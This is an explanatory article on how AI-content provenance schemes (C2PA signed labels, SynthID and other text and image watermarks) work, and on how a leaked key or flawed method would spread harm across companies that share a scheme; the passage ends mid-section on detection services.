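# What Happens When a Single Shared AI Provenance Scheme Is Broken

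## How hidden marks, secret keys and signed labels work

Provenance, in digital media, is information about where a piece of content came from and which tool made or changed it. It has become a pressing matter because generative AI now produces pictures, voices and prose that people struggle to tell from human work. According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer by Claude's developer, Anthropic, the European Union has required AI providers in its market to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, and about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice on how to do it. Several large AI companies now rely on one family of hidden marks, Google DeepMind's SynthID. If somebody defeats such a shared scheme, or one of its secrets leaks, the damage depends on how the marks work and which parts of the scheme have to stay secret.

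### A signed label and a hidden mark

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record that software attaches to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera. When someone takes a photograph, the camera records facts such as details about itself and computes a hash of the image, a short number that a public formula derives from the data and that changes if anyone alters the data. The camera then signs the facts and the hash together with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number, but creating one requires the private key. A certificate ties that key to its owner, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the issuers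 whose certificates count as trusted.

A signed label's hash ties it to one exact version of the content, so any later change invalidates the label unless the editing program adds a new record (C2PA, 2025). A valid signature establishes who vouched for the record and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not that its statements are true. Because the label is stored alongside the content, the two are easily separated. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that strip or break the label. Plain text has almost nowhere to store such a label, and C2PA records work for text only inside formats such as PDF and Office files, according to Microsoft's study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

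A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in the pixels, sound or choice of words, that software can detect but people cannot perceive. Software called an encoder adds the mark, and a detector tests for it. Copying the content copies the mark, so a watermark often survives a screenshot or being pasted into another document. A text mark also survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrase, according to Google's *SynthID* developer page, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken it. However, a watermark carries far less information than a signed record, and its detector gives a probabilistic result, while a signature check either passes or fails.

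Companies often use both. The C2PA standard even allows a watermark to hold a pointer to a signed record in an online store, so that software can fetch the record after the file has lost its own copy. Young and colleagues consider this pairing the most promising route to an answer that people can trust. (They also examine a third technique, fingerprinting, which compares content with a database of earlier items, and judge it unfit for that purpose.)

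Finding nothing proves little under either technique, so OpenAI's public checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark. A detected mark doesn't establish who wrote the text, either. If a person writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry Claude's mark, so Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* treats a detected mark only as a sign that Claude processed the text.

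### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and the choice hardly matters to the reader. The watermark is hidden in choices like this one. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude with its own key.

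The secret key here is a random number, or a list of them, that the company keeps private. For each new token, the software feeds the key and the last four tokens into a hash function to get a number called the seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if flipping a fair coin for each. The model then draws two candidates with its usual probabilities, and the software adds the one with the higher score to the text, breaking ties at random.

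Suppose the seed for "today was cold and" gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. If the model draws one of each, "overcast" wins. After a different four words, "grey" may get the 1 and win, so the text doesn't favour either word overall. On average the model's odds stay the same, because each candidate is equally likely to get the 1. An absurd word is no more likely to appear than before, since the model has to draw it first. To test whether readers notice, Dathathri and colleagues compared ratings of marked and unmarked answers across about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and thumbs-down by 0.02 per cent, both within the range of chance.

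The procedure raises the average score when the two candidates are different words. The winner then scores 0 only if both candidates do, so it scores 1 three times out of four. If the model gives two words equal probability, the candidates differ half the time, and the average score for that position is 0.625. If the next word is certain, both draws produce it, and the average stays at 0.5. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and so can't carry the mark. For the same reason, the mark is weak in factual passages, in computer code, and in text where a model has only corrected the punctuation.

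The detector needs the text and the key, but not the language model or the user's request. For every token, it recomputes the seed from the four tokens before and looks up the token's score, then averages the scores over the whole text. In text without the mark, the scores behave like fair coin flips, so the average of n scores is around 0.5, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure) of 0.5/√n. A mark would raise the average to about 0.55 if two positions in five offered an even choice between two words and the rest offered none.

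| Tokens scored | Standard deviation of the average | How far 0.55 lies above 0.5 | Unmarked texts that reach 0.55 by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.7 standard deviations | about 1 in 4 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 1.4 standard deviations | about 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.2 standard deviations | about 1 in 1,300 |

The same average is strong evidence of a mark in a long essay but almost none in a paragraph. Even for a long text, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and every cut-off produces two kinds of error. A false positive is unmarked content that the detector reports as marked, and a false negative is marked content that it reports as unmarked. For texts of 1,000 tokens, a cut-off of 0.537 would wrongly flag one unmarked text in a hundred and miss about a fifth of the marked texts in this example. Raising it to 0.55 would nearly eliminate false positives but miss half of the marked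 texts. Google's published text detector has two adjustable cut-offs and reports "uncertain" for scores between them.

The real scheme gets more scores from each token by running a knockout tournament of many rounds, with fresh coin flips for each round, instead of a single contest between two candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so 200 tokens yield 6,000 scores and the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.0065. A literal tournament of that depth would need over a billion candidates per token, so the software adjusts the model's probabilities to much the same effect. Adding rounds eventually stops helping, because each round uses up some of the freedom in the word choice and later rounds raise the average less. The software also skips any position where the same four tokens have come up before, since reusing the same flips could make the model repeat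 itself.

The detector works only with the key used to mark the text. If it checks the same 1,000 tokens with a different key, the numbers it gets have no connection to the choices the model made, and their average drops back to 0.5. One company's detector therefore can't recognize another company's marked text, even if both use the same published method. Anyone with the right key can both detect the mark and add it to other text, because both steps use the same numbers. Google tells developers to keep their settings private because others could otherwise easily replicate the mark.

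### How an image watermark works

Pictures have no list of candidate words, so the leading systems mark them differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which had by then marked over ten billion images and video frames. It adds the mark after an image model has finished the picture, so one encoder can mark pictures from any number of image models.

Both the encoder and the detector are neural networks, and Google trains them together. The encoder changes a picture slightly. The training software then damages the picture as ordinary use would, by cropping, rotating, compressing or filtering it, and the detector predicts whether it contains a mark. Over many rounds, training adjusts both networks to reduce wrong answers, while a limit on the visible difference keeps the mark from showing. Training, not an engineer, determines the pattern, which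 exists only in the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The detector reports whether the mark is present and separately reads its payload, extra bits that can identify, for instance, which of several customers of the same system made the picture. In the variant that Google offers to partners, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels carries 136 bits. Google tested it on 10,000 photographs under 30 kinds of everyday alteration, with the cut-off set for one false positive in a thousand under the harshest settings. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the marks, and 98.06 per cent when several alterations were combined at full strength. The payload is a little more fragile. In the tests, 99.59 per cent of its bits came through correctly, or about one wrong bit for every two pictures, so a system that needs the exact payload must use some of the bits for error correction. These tests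 measure how well the mark survives ordinary handling on a phone or a social network, and are little guide to how it would hold up against someone trying to defeat it.

### Broken methods and leaked keys

An attacker may attempt removal, which makes marked content test as unmarked, or forgery, which makes other content test as marked. Gowal and colleagues describe removal as a way to hide where a picture came from, and forgery as a way to pin an incriminating picture on someone else. A detector is useful only while both are difficult. A break is any event after which removal or forgery is easy enough that people can no longer rely on the detector's result.

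A scheme can break because its method is weak or because a secret has leaked. In a key compromise, someone who should not have a secret key learns it or becomes able to use it. If this happens to a text watermark, the hashing and coin flips are still sound, and the company can restore protection for future text by switching to a new key, though text already in circulation still carries the old mark. If someone instead finds an easy way to remove or forge the mark without knowing the key, a new key would have the same weakness, and the company would need a new method.

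Gesny and Giboulot (2026) make this distinction for image marks in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*. They object that research papers tend to group theft of the key and weaknesses of the neural network together as "security", although the two have different consequences and need different remedies.

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. It comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The reasoning is mostly practical. An owner can replace a key in a moment, but the method is in every copy of the software, many people know it, and it is slow to change.

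Signed metadata follows the principle closely. The standard is public, anyone can check a signature, and the only secret is the signer's private key. The text watermark mostly follows it too, since Google has published the method and working code and relies on a secret key. But checking for the mark requires that same key, so Google cannot simply give the public the tools to check. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) treats this as a basic problem of watermarking, because anything that lets outsiders detect a mark also reveals something that helps them remove or forge it. Researchers have proposed schemes in which one key embeds the mark and another only detects it, as with signatures. In the meantime, a company can keep its detector private or run it as an online service that returns answers without revealing the key. Even such a service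 carries some risk, and Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public.

Image watermarks built from neural networks only partly follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Gesny and Giboulot examined three published systems, from Meta and Adobe, and found that none uses a secret key in the marking. Such systems rely instead on outsiders not having their networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on marking three-dimensional scenes, presents the argument for this approach: if the detector never leaves the owner's servers, outsiders cannot run it, and nobody has to generate, distribute, store or replace keys. The paper rejects the approach because no other protection remains if the detector leaks or someone reconstructs it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, also holds that any design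 that hides its process instead of a key conflicts with the principle.

SynthID-Image's protection rests partly on keeping its networks private. Google has published the general design, and Gowal and colleagues discuss private keys for encoding the payload, so hidden networks are not the whole defence. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks at scale too expensive for outsiders, who can submit pictures but cannot see inside the networks. They acknowledge that this is easier than defending against someone who has the networks. The protection therefore weakens as more parties get access. They rate exposure as lowest when use is purely internal, and higher once other companies can mark their own pictures or the networks become public.

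Adding a proper key would help with only part of this. Gesny and Giboulot built a keyed system that carried up to 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best earlier system with the same network design. Their security result covers attempts to work out the key from marked pictures, but not weaknesses in the detector network, which they regard as a separate problem that needs other tools.

A network's private weights are arguably a very long key, since they are secret and the mark depends on them, but they are a poor one by Kerckhoffs's standard. Replacing them means training new networks and putting a new encoder into service. Gowal and colleagues note that Google can update a detector at any time, but that existing pictures keep the mark of the encoder that made them, so detectors must keep recognising the old version as well as the new one.

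## What AI companies share today and what they keep separate

Large AI companies share only parts of their marking systems. If they all ran Google's networks with Google's keys, a single break would spoil all their marks at once. For pictures, video and sound, four companies use the same method, but outsiders can't tell whether they also share its secrets. For text, Google and Anthropic use the same method with different keys, while OpenAI and the French company Mistral have each built their own method. For signed labels, companies share a standard and a list of trusted issuers, but each signs with its own private key.

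### Pictures, video and sound

Google announced SynthID, its image watermark, in August 2023. Of the companies that have since adopted it, OpenAI has the clearest public record. OpenAI had already been attaching signed labels to pictures since 2024, putting a visible mark on videos from its Sora model, and using an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its system for imitating voices. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to pictures made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, through which developers use its models. OpenAI says it did the same for audio on 31 July.

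The chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also put SynthID marks in media their tools generate, and Google has said Apple will do the same. Coverage within each company is incomplete. A picture from ChatGPT may lack a mark because it predates the scheme or came through a product, export route or file type that OpenAI doesn't yet support.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, more than 100 billion images and videos carried SynthID watermarks on 19 May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts the number of images and videos above 180 billion by 7 October. The two counts imply that Google and its partners marked roughly 570 million images and videos a day between those dates. Google reports about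 1 million checks a day, or roughly one for every 570 newly marked items.

Most of the public could not run a cross-company check until October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector site to everyone. Google had given access to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers in 2025. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a way to find out whether content came from Google's tools or those of its partners. Visitors sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and upload an image, video or sound file. The terms forbid bulk checking by software, and Google keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours.

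According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will "soon" recognise Apple's. ElevenLabs, a large maker of synthetic voices, is not among the current or upcoming companies, so people can't count on the site to recognise its recordings. For a picture, the site reports only whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments are marked.

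Before the site opened, anyone with a suspicious picture had to guess which company's tool to try. Simons notes that Google's Gemini app could detect only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's checker only those from OpenAI's. Both companies use SynthID, so something in the mark, or in the software that reads it, must differ between them.

### Whether the partners share a key

The best public evidence on what that difference might be is a paper by Gowal and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the image watermark. It describes three settings in which a company might deploy such a system.

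In the first, the system is an internal service. Google marks the output of its own models and keeps the encoder to itself, so nobody outside has both the original and marked versions of a picture, and Google controls who can use the secrets. It can still let outsiders use the detector, as it does through the public site.

In the second, Google offers the system as a service to other companies, which can use both the encoder and the detector. Those companies then have pairs of original and marked pictures, and potentially some of the secrets. They may also let their own users use the detector.

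In the third setting, the models are open, and the public can download the encoder, the detector or both. Gowal and colleagues consider removal so easy here that forgery matters more, and they put more weight on payloads that depend on a private key.

Google's own pictures fit the first setting, and those of OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao appear to fit the second, though how closely is unclear. OpenAI describes its use of SynthID only as a partnership with Google, without saying whether it runs the encoder on its own computers or sends its pictures to Google for marking. This affects how many places hold a copy of the encoder.

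Gowal and colleagues state that, in the service setting, the payload has to distinguish between customers who use the same system. Under that design, a picture from OpenAI would carry the same kind of mark as one from Google, but with a different identifying number. OpenAI's checker would read the number and ignore pictures with anyone else's. This would explain what Simons describes.

Separate keys or separately trained networks would explain it equally well. Gowal and colleagues mention hidden keys that a system might use to encode payloads, and Google could have given each partner its own. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, is not the only one, and the paper allows for several SynthID models in use at once in different settings. The paper also warns that openly releasing a model could raise the risk to similar models that stay private.

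Public sources do not establish whether the partners use separate image keys. If they share a key and only the payload identifies the company, their marks stay distinct only as long as outsiders can't write a company's number into a picture. If each partner has its own key, a leak at one need not expose the others. In either case, Google can read all four companies' marks, since its site does so.

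### Signed labels

According to InfoQ (2026), AI providers have converged on the C2PA standard for images, audio and video. Meta is among those that use it. OpenAI has gone through C2PA's conformance programme, and a checker that reads one of OpenAI's labels can confirm that a trusted OpenAI issuer signed it. Anthropic attaches the same kind of label to files that Claude produces, such as PNG, JPG and SVG images.

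Each company signs with its own key, so someone who stole Anthropic's key could not sign as OpenAI. The companies share the trust list. Software that uses the list accepts a valid signature from any issuer on it, so a mistake about one issuer affects everyone who uses the list.

Anthropic uses Google's method for watermarking text but doesn't watermark the pixels of Claude's pictures. The pictures carry only a signed label, so a failure of SynthID's image networks would not affect them. However, a screenshot removes all trace of where a picture came from.

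### Text

Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Anthropic uses the same method with a separate key, and is the only other major provider that has publicly confirmed using it. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide because it has not found a durable way to limit it by region.

Anthropic's mark covers Claude's apps and API, as well as Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Six older models on Anthropic's list of supported models may not mark text reliably if the user changes the settings that control how freely the model picks its words. The software adds the mark as the model chooses each word, so it presumably needs Anthropic's key wherever the model runs, including in the cloud partners' data centres.

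OpenAI instead introduced its own watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October. It had previously offered a classifier, a program that guessed whether a machine had written a text, but shelved it in 2023, according to Information Age.

textGrain combines two older ideas. In the Red-Green method, the key divides the vocabulary into red and green words at each position, and the software nudges the model towards the green ones. The replies stay varied, but the nudge distorts the model's odds. The Gumbel-max method goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number for each candidate word, adds it to the logarithm of that word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. If the numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each word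 wins exactly as often as the model intended. The drawback is repetition: the key gives the same numbers every time, so the same request tends to get the same reply.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method keeps the model's probabilities unchanged while letting replies vary. At each step, the software picks at random from a set of alternatives, with an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use. This variety makes the watermark's signal weaker.

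The detector also works differently from SynthID-Text's. In one test the paper studies, each token gets a value Y between 0 and 1 that depends on the key, and the software adds up −log(1 − Y) over the whole text. In unmarked text the values spread evenly and each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text has more high values, which raise the total. SynthID-Text's detector averages random 0s and 1s, so it could not find this mark even if someone gave it OpenAI's key.

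*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its watermark detector. OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag about one in a hundred unmarked texts. It found the watermark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (some 150 words) and about 95 per cent of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where wording can vary less. The detection rate fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed.

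OpenAI also reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, gives a detection rate of 91 to 95 per cent for Mistral's own method on 256-token replies, with a false-positive target of one in a thousand. Mistral reported that this method outperformed both textGrain and SynthID-Text with a similar loss of variety. The three can't be ranked from these numbers because Mistral used a stricter cut-off than OpenAI and different language models, and each company tested its own product.

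Mistral's design also uses many keys instead of one, grouped into several keyrings. The system secretly picks one keyring for each request so that repeated requests get different replies. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings with up to eight keys in each, or 512 keys for one company.

These methods have a common ancestor. Anthropic traces SynthID-Text to a family that began with Aaronson's 2022 proposal, and both textGrain and Keyrings build on the Gumbel-max method. All of them replace the random draw used to choose words with one that depends on a secret key. A flaw in one company's procedure would not affect the others, but a general attack on key-driven word choice might.

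Companies also keep access to their text detectors separate. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for access, and its tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that writers and readers therefore have no independent way to confirm a company's result.

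OpenAI's text mark also covers less text than Anthropic's. OpenAI is bringing it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can turn it on for some models. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text doesn't carry the mark by default. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let other companies use the method with their own keys, as Anthropic did with Google's method.

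The table sets out each layer.

| Layer | Pictures, video and sound with SynthID | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Shared by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Shared by Google and Anthropic; separate at OpenAI and Mistral |
| Trained model | Not disclosed. Google offers partners a variant called SynthID-O, but which companies run which networks is not public | None needed to add the mark |
| Key | Not disclosed | Separate for each company |
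| Payload | Separate for each customer by design; the values in use are not disclosed | Anthropic's mark identifies no user or organisation; OpenAI's detector reports only whether a mark is present |
| Detector | Google's public site covers all four companies; OpenAI's own checker covers only OpenAI | Separate, with restricted access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Signing trust list | Shared through C2PA, with separate signing keys | Shared for text inside files such as PDF; plain text has no signed label |

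### What pushes companies together

Much of the timing is due to European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial, as far as that is technically feasible. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text and a transition period for systems already on the market. Anthropic has used that period to add marking to the output of its older models.

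The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. Adobe lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic records, logging and fingerprints among the options the Act leaves open. The detail comes from a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission drew up for companies that want a recognised way to comply. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) summarised the first draft, in which signatories commit to several layers of marking that they can apply at different stages of production. OpenAI announced its support on 11 June 2026, after the Commission had published the code (OpenAI, *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic signed in July. The code has roughly 190 signatories, far more than the number of companies known to use SynthID, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to Google's mark.

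Companies can provide several layers of marking more easily if one is ready-made. A company that already attaches signed labels to its pictures still needs a mark that survives a screenshot. Building its own image watermark would mean training and testing new networks, but the company can add Google's encoder without changing its image model. For pictures, this convenience probably matters more than the law, since the Act would have accepted OpenAI's own mark.

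A common mark would also reduce the work of checking files. Gowal and colleagues expect social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data to run detectors on most of what people share online. Detection would then happen far more often than marking, and each additional scheme would require running another detector on every file. This was one reason Google wanted a single mark for all its own models, and the same reasoning applies to a platform that receives pictures from a dozen companies.

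Regulators would like something similar for text. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques against five criteria from the Act. One criterion, interoperability, concerns whether a single detection method could work for every provider and technology. Another, reliability, includes how hard it is for an outsider to learn and forge the mark.

With today's text watermarks, those two criteria conflict. A program that could test for every company's mark would need every company's key, so whoever ran it could put any company's mark on any text. A central service could avoid this by passing each text to the companies' own detectors and collecting the answers, but every company would then see the texts people wanted to check.

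## How one failure reaches every company that shares the scheme

A failure can reach only the companies that share the part of the scheme that broke. That part may be a published method, a trained model, a secret key or the service people use to check content. Each fails in its own way and needs a different precaution to limit the damage. Companies often share more than one of these parts.

### The same method with separate keys

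Google and Anthropic mark text this way. If somebody stole Anthropic's key, they could put Claude's mark on text that Claude never handled, the kind of forgery that *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) warns about. They might also be able to remove the mark from real Claude text, a risk that *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) raises for any detection key in wide circulation. Anthropic would need a new key. Google's mark would be safe because it has a different key, so Google would not need to do anything.

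A flaw in the method would affect both companies at once, and new keys would not fix it. A mild version already exists, since thorough rewriting weakens or removes both marks. A worse flaw would let someone forge or remove the mark easily without changing the text much. Signed labels on PDF and Office files would still work. So would the text marks of OpenAI and Mistral, unless the flaw affected every method that uses a key to choose words.

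Companies that share a method may also share the software that implements it. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), Google released its text-marking code under an open licence in October 2024, and the code became part of Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. A programming error in that code would affect every company that copied it, even if the mathematics and the keys were sound. A company that wrote its own version from the published description would avoid that error, though it might make others. Anthropic has not said whose code it runs.

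Separate keys limit the damage from a leak only if they have separate origins. If one supplier generates keys for several customers and keeps copies, a break-in at the supplier exposes them all. A faulty random-number generator in shared software could also make several companies' keys easy to guess. To reduce these risks, each company can generate its own key and share copies only with those who need them.

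### The same trained model with different payloads

Companies that use the same trained image model share much more, because the model is itself part of the secret. If Google's partners use the same networks and differ only in their payloads, a single weakness in those networks, or one stolen copy, would expose all the partners' pictures. It would also expose Google's if Google marks its own pictures with the same version.

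A different payload wouldn't protect any of the companies against removal, because once the detector can't find the mark, it doesn't matter whose number the picture carried. Text marks and signed labels would keep working. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers who use its checking service, describes separate results for the signed label and the SynthID mark, so a user could still rely on the label if the file still had one.

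Adding partners makes such a failure more likely, because they get pairs of original and marked pictures and possibly some of the secrets. Gowal and colleagues write that pairs make attacks significantly easier, especially on systems like theirs that add the mark to a finished picture, since the two versions differ only by the mark. Google could reduce the exposure by marking partners' pictures on its own servers, which would keep the encoder in one place, but partners would still have both versions of every picture. Gowal and colleagues also mention giving trusted customers only the encoder, so that a leak at a customer would not release a detector.

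Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing one model can also weaken similar ones that stay private. An outsider can study a public model without query limits or monitoring, and any weakness they find may also exist in the private ones. A company that releases a small or older variant it considers expendable might therefore still put its main model at risk.

#### Weaknesses that pass from one version to the next

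A new version may not end the problem either. Gowal and colleagues note that a vulnerability might be "inherited" between versions, but they don't explain how. The most likely reason is that a company builds each version much like the last, with the same design, similar training pictures and the same simulated damage. Releasing a new version would not remove a weakness that came from any of these.

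A weakness in the encoder is harder to repair than one in the detector. An improved detector works on old pictures as well as new ones, and Google can adjust its cut-offs without retraining by changing the sample of marked and unmarked pictures used to set them. If the encoder's marks are too similar, for example, Google can vary them more in future but can't alter the pictures already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues therefore give more weight to threats that only the encoder can address.

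Old versions have to stay in service too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets signatories retire a detector only if they replace it with one that performs at least as well and still detects previously marked content. The rule has no exception for a broken version. If outsiders learned to forge version 1 marks, the forgeries would still count as genuine after every company had moved to version 2, unless the detector treated version 1 marks differently.

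#### What payload checks can do

A detector can limit forgery by checking not only for a mark but also that its payload is one the company could have issued. This helps little if the payload is just a customer number, because anyone who learned to write payloads could write OpenAI's. It helps more if the company derives the payload from a private key, so that outsiders can't work out a valid one. Gowal and colleagues also train the encoder to tie each mark to its picture, so a mark copied from one picture is less likely to pass on another.

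A company that insisted on a matching payload would reject some of its own pictures because, as Rijo points out, a picture can count as marked even when its payload is too damaged to read. Gowal and colleagues tested detection by payload alone, counting how many bits matched the expected ones. Under the harshest settings, this found about 98.9 per cent of the marks, compared with 99.7 per cent for the usual test. When several alterations were combined at full strength, the payload test found about 92 per cent and the usual test about 98 per cent.

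A company can also keep a fingerprint, a short numerical description, of every picture it makes. A forged picture would then need both a valid payload and a match in the company's database. The same database could help recognise a picture whose mark somebody had removed, if the picture still looked much like the original.

Storing a fingerprint of every marked item is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete old entries. At the rate Google and its partners mark images and videos, keeping fingerprints for 30 days would mean storing about 17 billion of them, and older items would lose this protection. The European code allows fingerprinting as an optional addition to a mark, but not as a replacement for one.

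### The same secret key

If several companies use one key, a leak at any of them exposes them all equally, however careful the others were. A new key would protect new content, but every company would have to switch to it. Signed labels are unaffected because they use separate keys.

No companies are publicly known to share a watermark key, so this example is hypothetical. It assumes six companies, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of letting a key it holds leak. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, not estimated from records.

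Suppose that the six companies each hold a copy of one common key, and each has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the year without leaking it. If leaks at different companies are independent, the chance that all six get through is 0.98⁶, or 88.6 per cent, which leaves an 11.4 per cent chance of at least one leak. Any leak affects all six, so the average number of companies affected per year is 6 × 0.114, or 0.68.

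With six separate keys, the chance that at least one company has a leak is still 11.4 per cent. But a leak now affects only the company where it happens, so the expected number of affected companies is 6 × 0.02, or 0.12, which is less than a fifth of the number with a shared key.

In a third arrangement, one custodian holds the common key and marks content for everybody. The key exists in only one place, and the chance of a leak is 2 per cent. The expected number of companies affected is 6 × 0.02, again 0.12, but a leak affects all six at once.

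| Arrangement | Chance of any leak in a year | Expected number of companies affected | Chance that all six fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common key, a copy at each company | 11.4% | 0.68 | 11.4% |
| One common key, held only by a custodian | 2% | 0.12 | 2% |
| Six separate keys, one at each company | 11.4% | 0.12 | About 1 in 16 billion |

The averages in the last two rows are equal, but the risks are very different. With separate keys, a bad year usually means that one company's mark is unreliable and the other five still work. With a custodian, all six marks fail together, on average in one year out of 50. A custodian's yearly risk might also differ from an ordinary company's, because it could afford better protection but the key to six companies' marks would be a more attractive target. It would still be safer than six copies of a common key as long as its yearly risk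 stayed below 11.4 per cent.

Companies that share a key take on one another's risk of a leak. In this example, each company's risk rises from 2 to 11.4 per cent when it joins the common key. If one of the six is careless and has a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the risk for all of them rises to 18.6 per cent. With separate keys, only the careless company would face the higher risk.

The expected damage grows faster than the number of companies sharing the scheme, because each new company is both another place a leak can start and another company a leak can harm. With 12 companies, the expected number affected is 2.58 if they share one key and 0.24 if each has its own.

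The same calculation applies to one company that stores its key in several places. If Anthropic and the three cloud companies that offer Claude each hold a copy of Anthropic's key, and each copy has the same 2 per cent risk, the yearly chance of a leak is 7.8 per cent.

#### If leaks are not independent

The calculation treats leaks at different companies as independent, but one event could cause several. The companies might store their keys in the same vendor's product or use the same cloud provider, or one group of attackers might use the same technique against all six.

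The expected number of separate keys leaked each year stays at 0.12 however closely the leaks are linked, because averages add up. But linked leaks make a joint failure far more likely. If half of each company's risk comes from a single event that exposes every key and has a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance that all six separate keys leak in the same year is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 16 billion.

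A common key looks somewhat better under this assumption because the leaks overlap. The chance of at least one leak falls from 11.4 to 6.9 per cent, and the expected number of companies affected falls from 0.68 to 0.41. If all six companies always leak together, all three arrangements have the same 2 per cent chance of losing everything, so separate keys need separate storage as well. If no two companies ever leak in the same year, the chance of a leak under a common key is 12 per cent, so the 11.4 per cent under independence is already close to the worst case.

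#### Storing keys in hardware

Companies can also lower the 2 per cent itself by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and does the calculations with it internally. The key never appears in the server's memory, so an intruder who takes over the server can't copy it. The intruder may still be able to use the key by sending requests to the device, but only until the company cuts off access. That is still a key compromise, though a shorter one, and the device's records may show what the intruder did.

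This suits signed labels, which need one signature per file. The European code already commits companies to keeping signing keys confidential, but it doesn't specify equipment. It makes an exception where software can't handle a key securely, for example when a model runs on the user's own machine.

Such devices are less suited to watermarks. A text watermark uses its key for every word, as fast as the model writes. A module could hold a master key and issue temporary keys for daily use, but those would be in ordinary memory on the machines that run the model. Networks that watermark images are even harder to protect this way, because the network itself is the secret and the processors that mark the pictures have to load all of it.

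#### Checking with a public key

Verification with a public key would reduce the number of places where a forger could steal the secret needed to forge the mark. As with signed labels, a company could let newspapers and social networks check content themselves while keeping that secret in the encoder.

Such watermarks are still at the research stage. *PP-Mark* (2026) presents one for AI-generated pictures that outsiders can verify without a central service and that also addresses forgery. It also notes that easier checking makes media easier to trace, which could harm people who need anonymity. Gowal and colleagues plan future work on public detection with cryptographic signatures, which they expect to require larger payloads.

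A public detection key would help much less against removal, because anyone could test whether an altered picture still carried the mark. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* discusses the danger that such widely usable keys pose to the mark. It also notes that someone allowed to check content in one setting could use the same key elsewhere, which is a reason to limit what each detector can do.

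### The same detection service

A fault in Google's public detector site would affect all four companies whose marks it reads, even if they share nothing else. The severity depends on whether the site goes down, gives wrong answers or leaks its secrets.

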